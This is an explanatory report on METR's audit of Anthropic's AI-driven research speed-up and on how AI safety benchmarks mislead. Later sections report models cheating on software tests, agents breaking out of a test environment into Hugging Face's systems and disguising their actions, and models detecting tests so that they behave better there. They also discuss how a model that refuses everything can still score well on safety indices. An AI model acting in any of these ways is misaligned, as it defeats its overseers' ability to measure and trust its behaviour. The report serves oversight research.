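METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates:

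| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

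Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR wrote at the top of the report that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable if METR is right, since knowing how to speed up research would help every competitor. But a company protecting its commercial lead could give the same reason, and readers can't check the redacted text to tell which motive applies.

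METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

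The difference between 1.97 and 2 would be trivial if Anthropic's safety policy did not treat a doubling as a danger sign. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's threshold, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

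Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

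Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out its doubts, and nobody who graded the company on the published report could have known this. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing alone doesn't establish that METR's work prompted the change.

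### What readers can check

The published report gives readers much more to work with on some findings than on others:

| METR's finding | What the public can examine | What the public cannot examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | The trend in AECI, its margin of error and the effect of other assumptions | The redacted supporting evidence and the unreleased models |
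| AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration | The estimate and METR's stated uncertainty | METR's reasons for it |
| No bottleneck seems likely to prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
| The August report should have said "roughly two" | The public report and quotations from the private one | The rest of the private report |

Readers can therefore partly check the first condition of Anthropic's threshold, but they must take METR's word on the second, which concerns the role of AI.

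Even the part outsiders can test relies on a benchmark index, the kind of proxy metric that auditors were supposed to look beyond. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The redacted evidence might help show which is right. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish, which may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it.

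The findings had an effect anyway. AP (2026) reported the doubling on the day METR published it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. All of these forecasters then moved their predictions earlier, and they now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They added the condition "if they're right". Their calculation depends on METR's 80% figure, and the public can't see the basis for that figure.

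### Independence from the company

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They propose an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

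METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can evidently manage without the companies' money.

Gyges (2026) nevertheless argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where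 it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure makes readers aware of a possible bias but does not remove it, while a strict ban might exclude many of the few people able to do the work.

### When an auditor criticises its host

METR could not have done this work without Anthropic's permission, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It has criticized Anthropic publicly before, which offers some reassurance. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on offered little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the longer assessment.

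One company's tolerance of one critical review doesn't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a major product. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

OpenAI's agreements show how much an audit's scope depends on the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Brundage and colleagues propose adding outside pressure by writing audit requirements into government contracts. A law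 can go further, as New York City's rule on audits of hiring software does.

### Redaction and trust

Confidential audits can produce public reports without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk of AI agents inside the companies escaping human control. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to reveal how they monitor their agents than how they outpace rivals in research.

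A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February risk report, but noted that the report only summarised private tests, monitoring and survey results on which it relied substantially. METR did not review whether leaving out the full evidence was appropriate. A statement about redactions would therefore have given readers little idea of how much evidence they were missing.

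Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues against relying on an auditor's verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. She also doubts that audits can verify much at present, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute.

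Brundage and colleagues answer worries about secrecy by pointing to other industries, where independent auditors read private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The comparison with financial auditing is weaker for a question like METR's, which is whether an AI system might escape control. Two accountants with the same books should reach much the same verdict because they follow established rules. AI evaluators have no settled methods for measuring this risk, as Cotra says, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

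Someone other than the auditor could still read the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending it to regulators in some cases, and Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it. Unlike METR's other readers, a congressional committee could make Anthropic's executives explain the redacted evidence under oath.

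## Whether safety and ethics scores measure what they name

Published grades and confidential audits both depend on tests. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rested partly on a benchmark index, and the benefits office would rely on benchmarks if it chose a vendor by its safety score. Such a score can mislead even if nobody cheats, because a test presented as a measure of harmlessness may mostly measure how capable a model is or how readily it refuses requests.

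### How refusals become a safety score

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index on 1 December. The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four are public, and the company wrote the fifth to test whether common tricks can get round a model's refusals.

Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Its *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests it refuses, and its *compliance rate* is the share of harmless ones it answers. One of the five evaluations shares its name with *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one. Experts wrote the harmful prompts to try to defeat a model's safeguards on subjects such as explosives, terrorism and financial crime. A model that refuses every request that mentions explosives does well on the harmful prompts but badly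 on the harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis then takes a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious. As an ordinary weighted average, with w as the weight on refusals, the calculation would be:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

Suppose Model A refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and answers 92%. These figures are invented:

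| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 88.0 | 91.0 | B |
| 0.60 | 89.6 | 90.8 | B |
| 0.75 | 92.0 | 90.5 | A |
| 0.80 | 92.8 | 90.4 | A |

The models tie when the weight is two-thirds. Each behaves the same in every row, so which one ranks first depends on how serious the rater thinks one mistake is compared with the other. A high weight might suit a homework site for children, while a lower one might suit a hospital pharmacy, whose staff need straight answers about overdoses.

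A weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones can still favor a model that refuses everything. If refusing harmful requests has a weight of 0.75, that model scores 75, just ahead of one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 88% of harmless ones (74.5). Multiplying the two rates would give the model that refuses everything a score of zero. A rater can also publish the rates separately and let readers choose their own weights.

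Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a separate figure for each hazard and includes a description of the test in the measure. Its figure for chemical weapons is the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards "within one attempt", which was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Separate figures are harder to put in a headline than a single grade, but readers can at least see that this one doesn't cover repeated attempts.

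A score also depends on how the model was tested. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests or replies. This is a sensible way to find out what a determined wrongdoer could do with each model. But if the benefits office's vendor ran an open-weight model behind a good classifier, the office's chatbot might be safer than the model was in the test.

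The index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes the score easier to defend as a measure of appropriate refusal, but it also means the score covers less than the word "safety" suggests. A model could top the index and still wrongly tell part-time workers that they can't claim housing support.

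### One set of answers, five scorers

Even for refusals, somebody has to decide what counts as an unsafe answer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much that decision matters. It splits each of five popular benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI providers, into its prompts and its *scorer*. The scorer includes the model that judges the answers, its instructions, the scale and the pass mark.

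They then put every set of prompts to 13 open models and graded the answers with every scorer, which made 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt only once, and all five scorers graded the same answer. Any difference between scorers on a given set of prompts therefore came from the grading. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
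| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help with something a provider's policy forbids | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A company could use the first row to show that its competitors' models were nearly always unsafe and the last row to show that its own were mostly safe, without making up any answers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated nearly every answer poorly regardless of the prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared the models' rankings.

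The paper's main result is that a model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The median standard deviations were 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the paper calls the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. The design also can't separate the effect of the judging model from that of its instructions or its pass mark. Still, a report that gives a safety score and its prompts but not its scorer probably omits the more important of the two.

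The effect on rankings was uneven. Google's Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models throughout, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more. A model tuned for finance ranged over nine places, and the three least stable models had all been trained further for a specialist field. This is a problem for the benefits office because a vendor might well train an open model on benefit rules, and an off-the-shelf ranking is least dependable for that sort of product.

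### When two tests of the same harm disagree

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked, harm by harm, whether different benchmarks agree. They used rank correlations, which run from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). They compared two figures for each category. The first is the average agreement between different benchmarks on that category. The second is the average agreement, within one benchmark, between that category and all the others:

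| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If the categories measured distinct harms, the first figure would be clearly larger than the second. Only four of the ten categories passed this test, all by small margins, and fraud did best. For privacy, a model's rank depended much more on which benchmark had tested it than on anything the benchmarks measured in common. The researchers matched categories by label, so some of the disagreement may arise because benchmarks use the same label for prompts about quite different matters. A reader who sees only the label still can't tell which of those matters a score covers.

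They also read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some asked how people could use surveillance cameras or data breaches to get private information. One scorer would penalise any substantial explanation, while another would penalise only usable instructions. Other prompts touched on race or politics. Models often declined these but explained why, and a scorer checking for ethical concerns might mark the explanation as unsafe. These disagreements are about where discussion ends and assistance begins, and a better judging model won't settle them.

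Safety tests for agents have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares four agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, F1, combines *recall* (the share of unsafe records the model catches) and *precision* (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right).

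F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the version they used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 doesn't directly count harmless records that are correctly identified. Averaging the success rates on unsafe and harmless records would have given the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

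Wang and colleagues also found that the three benchmarks most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst score on recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it got 4% right. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of a weak model's good score may come from incompetence. Because the rankings differ, a developer can't use any one of these benchmarks as an agent's overall safety score. The benchmarks set out to test different behaviours, and the researchers accept that the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid.

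Their results also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many claims about what safe models have in common are based on not many more than seven models.

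### Safety and general capability

Another worry is that safety scores measure ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company can do this in good faith if any smarter model scores higher on its safety benchmark.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. Each model's score on this combination was its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then correlated the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking by capability.

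Scores on two tests that people used to measure alignment rose with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to 80 conversations, had a correlation with capability of 0.79. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, had one of 0.62. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench tracked capability more closely than many capability tests track each other. MT-Bench also had a correlation of 0.80 with the computing power used in training. Both tests probably track capability because they measure what people prefer, and people prefer cleverer assistants.

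A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. A more capable chatbot may give fewer wrong answers about housing support, and the woman who lost two months of payments wouldn't care whether the improvement came from safety research. The source of the improvement matters to anyone judging whether a company's safety team achieved anything that a bigger model wouldn't have. Ren and colleagues also warned against treating a low correlation as proof that a benchmark is good, since a bad benchmark can have one too.

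Wang and colleagues later found a less consistent pattern. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, and it correlated with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60). But in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail and leaking, more capable models did more of both. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, and shrank to −0.16 when newer models brought the total to 40. For resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, the correlation was +0.08 at first and +0.34 in the larger group. These changes are uncertain enough that there may have been no real shift, but none of these correlations is close to the 0.79 for MT-Bench.

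A benchmark's scoring method can matter as much as its questions. When Wang and colleagues measured capability with the knowledge test MMLU, it had a correlation of +0.71 with the average success rate on R-Judge's harmful and harmless records, but +0.16 with the success rate on harmless records alone. Both calculations used the same agents, records and answers.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than growth in general ability would predict. So the 2024 result still stands for benchmarks of human preference, but not every safety score is just a measure of general ability. The fair test is to report each safety benchmark's correlation with capability alongside its results, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

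### From a test score to harm

Even a valid measure of refusal falls short of measuring danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with engineering risk assessment, which considers how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. It found that 79% of the benchmarks relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those justified their levels in a principled way. About 81% tested only for risks that their makers already knew about, and 68% used single exchanges rather than whole conversations. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

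They suggest weighting each failure rate by how often the relevant requests occur in real use:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a category that makes up one request in 100, and 90% in a category that makes up one in 10,000. In a million requests, it will give about 100 harmful answers in the first category and 10 in the second, so the category with the higher refusal rate produces more failures. Whether it also does more harm depends on how severe the failures are, which this calculation leaves out.

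Yu and colleagues tested a fuller version on chatbots' replies to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each failed to give a good reply 12.5% of the time. The researchers still put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mostly because they estimated that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The figure depends on rough assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help, and it doesn't measure actual harm.

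Companies may not rely on public benchmarks to judge their deployed products. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations used user logs, user feedback and *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, instead of published benchmarks. Several interviewees didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published, and only one updated his regularly. He estimated an expiry date for each set of questions because he assumed models would soon learn from any he made public.

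Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent an industry. Still, it is telling that people who build these tests for a living rely on something else when they have a product to launch. Benchmark makers who get no feedback from users also have little reason to keep their benchmarks accurate, which may explain some of what Yu and colleagues found.

### Who sets the standard for ethics

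Raters disagree about the right answers to ethical questions that go beyond conduct most people would call harmful. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark maker working on mental health who found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held repeated discussions and several rounds of marking to bring them closer together. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was information worth keeping, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. She wanted benchmarks to cover the range of views.

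A benchmark's scores depend on how it handles disagreement among raters. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters accept an answer. A benchmark that needs a single verdict may drop the question if the raters don't produce one, while a benchmark that records disagreement reports that 60 accepted the answer. Dropping disputed questions makes a benchmark more consistent, but it also removes the questions for which a buyer most needs to know whose views the model's answers reflect.

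Some raters borrow their standards from laws or company policies. *FORTRESS* ties its categories to laws and conventions, such as the American statute on organised crime and the matching UN convention. Legislatures have some claim to represent the public, though laws differ between countries and plenty of lawful conduct is unethical. The five benchmarks in the crossed evaluation borrowed from AI providers' usage policies, so companies in the industry being tested had helped to write the standards. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to state whose values they used and which choices people contest, which would inform readers without settling the disputes.

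Political bias is the hardest case, and two companies have tried to score it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

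Anthropic followed in November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. One request might be for an essay in favour of raising housing support, and the other for one in favour of cutting it. A grading model then judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing.

Both companies tested whether a model treats the two sides alike, without ruling on which side is right. A grader can assess that, and the test catches a real fault, such as a model that writes three careful pages for one side and lectures the user instead of writing the other side's essay. But equal treatment is a political standard too. Someone who thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side will see two equally persuasive essays as a distortion. Both tests also centre on American politics, where "both sides" has a fairly clear meaning. In a country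 with six parties, the testers would first have to choose which sides to compare.

The choice of measure also affects the result here. In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Llama 4 scored 66%. But Llama 4 acknowledged opposing arguments slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (31% against 28%). A model that refused both requests in every pair would count as perfectly even-handed, so Anthropic had to report refusals separately. A safety index has to count unanswered harmless questions for a similar reason.

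OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all replies, including recipes and computer code, so it depends on how rarely people discuss politics with ChatGPT as well as how fairly it responds when they do. The rate among political conversations would measure fairness more directly. Each company also used one of its own models as the main grader. Both choices were disclosed, so critics can object to them, but a fairness score is more persuasive when the people most likely to feel unfairly treated have had a say in the test.

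Developers who can choose their own prompts, scorer and pass mark have some control over the result, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't settle what makes an evaluation valid for a particular claim. The table sorts some common claims by how well current scores can support them.

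| Claim | Can a score support it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model refuses flagrantly harmful requests far more often than another | Yes, well | The safest and least safe models kept their places when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts and scorers |
| One model is much readier than another to help with fraud | Yes, fairly well | Different benchmarks ranked models in much the same order |
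| A model gives unsafe answers a certain percentage of the time | Only under a stated protocol | Five scorers rated between 12% and 97% of the same answers unsafe |
| One middle-ranked model is safer than another | Only under a stated protocol | Some models moved six to nine places |
| A model strikes a good balance between caution and usefulness | Only under a stated protocol | The order can depend on the weight given to refusals |
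| A model treats opposing political requests alike | Only under a stated protocol | The result depends on the topics, the grader and the definition of a "side" |
| A model respects privacy or avoids hateful content | Not yet | Benchmarks disagree about which models do so |
| A model has the right values | Not yet | People disagree about the standard |
| A deployed system does little harm | Not yet | Few tests consider severity, use or what happened to people afterwards |
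| A model is free of unforeseen dangers | Not yet | Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks in 210 that looked for them |

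## How developers and models raise a score without behaving better

A developer that chooses its own prompts and pass mark can usually choose how many attempts to make as well. Suppose the vendor of the benefits chatbot builds several versions, each of which would answer exactly 80% of benefits questions correctly in the long run. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 200 questions and publishes only the best result. The luck of the draw gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, because √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) is about 0.028. The best score then depends on how many versions the vendor tries:

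| Versions tried | Expected best score | Winner's long-run accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 80% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 80% |
| 20 | 85.3% | 80% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 80% |

A buyer who sees only the 85.3% may think the vendor has improved its chatbot by five points. If the vendor tested the same version on 200 new questions, the expected score would be back at 80%. Longer tests also help, since trying twenty versions on 2,000 questions each adds only 1.7 points.

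Real versions are rarely equally good, so the top scorer is usually somewhat better than the others as well as luckier. The best-known dispute over this practice is partly about how much of a winning score comes from quality and how much from luck.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined the voting site Chatbot Arena. They combined the site's published data with comparisons they collected themselves, about two million in total, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

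"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that the site's operator, LMArena, had let some developers test unreleased versions of their models in private and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart.

The researchers also found that large developers got more of the site's data, which shows what its users ask and which replies they prefer. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of this data in a model's training mix, its win rate on an automated test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve.

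LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that private testing helps developers find the version people prefer. It objected that the training experiment used an automated judge instead of the Arena's voters, and pointed out that a published model keeps collecting new votes, which gradually correct for early luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

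New votes are a good answer to the problem in the table above, but they don't help if a developer has tuned a version to the voters' tastes, because new voters will like it for the same reasons. Meta advertised second place for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the version that people could download got its own entry, it came 32nd, a gap too large for luck to explain.

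LMArena said Meta should have been clearer about the customised version, and it revised its policies before the paper came out. Afterwards, it said it would change how it chooses which models to compare. But it kept private testing and declined to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public could not try them. Readers of the leaderboard therefore still could not tell how many versions a developer had tested before getting a published score.

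### Settings, and results left out

A developer can also raise a score by changing the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on a set of puzzle games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue. With both on, the score tripled. The model also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

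The new score may well be a fairer measure of what the model can do for a customer who uses the same settings. But OpenAI looked into the settings because the low score puzzled it, and developers have little reason to investigate a surprisingly high score. If every company corrects only the errors that hurt it, published scores will drift upwards even though each correction is justified. A rater that compared GPT-5.6 Sol's new score with a rival's score from the official set-up would also be comparing models tested under different settings.

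A vendor can also appear to make progress by leaving out results. If it reruns ten safety tests on an unchanged chatbot, some scores will rise by chance and others will fall, and it can publish only the rises without reporting a false number. Readers could discount small rises if they knew the margin of error, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A chance gain of a point or two can also change which model ranks first on a saturated benchmark, where the best models' scores are hard to tell apart. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

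### When the model does the cheating

A model can distort its own score by finding shortcuts, even if its developer does nothing. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's summary, and they approved it with this finding included.

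The test was supposed to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is roughly how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. A less careful evaluator could have published the highest one, which would have made the model look very capable.

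A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find weaknesses in software. Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit their transcripts, and they disguised some of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI had not asked for any of this, so a model can game a score even when its developer wants an accurate one.

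### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it will in use. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Suppose a benefits agent closes claims without approval in 1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 20% when it doesn't. The first version recognises 60% of tests, so its failure rate in testing is:

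0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

A new version behaves the same as the old one except that it recognises 95% of tests. Its failure rate in testing falls to just under 2%. On a scorecard this would look like a large improvement in safety, although both versions fail about 20% of the time in real work, where neither treats the task as a test.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers measure evaluation awareness mostly by using a second model to find passages that mention a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, applied this method to OpenAI's o3 at successive stages of training. While OpenAI was rewarding o3 for solving hard tasks, and before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks tested alignment.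 The awareness seems to have been a by-product of learning to earn rewards, since a model that works out how it is graded can often score higher.

Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning can miss it. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which pressured o3 to falsify records, the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% late in training to 2.7% in the released model. The misconduct rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether this was a major success for safety training or the model had learned not to mention the test.

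Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure could be good news for anyone who relies on the tests, but OpenAI warned in the document it published with the model that it could also be a bad sign, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

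A better method is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. The benefits example shows the same pattern, which means that some good test results depend on the model's awareness of the test.

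### What the model thinks the test is for

In more recent OpenAI work, however, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. They checked whether agents working on long tasks responded properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests understated how safely they behaved in real use.

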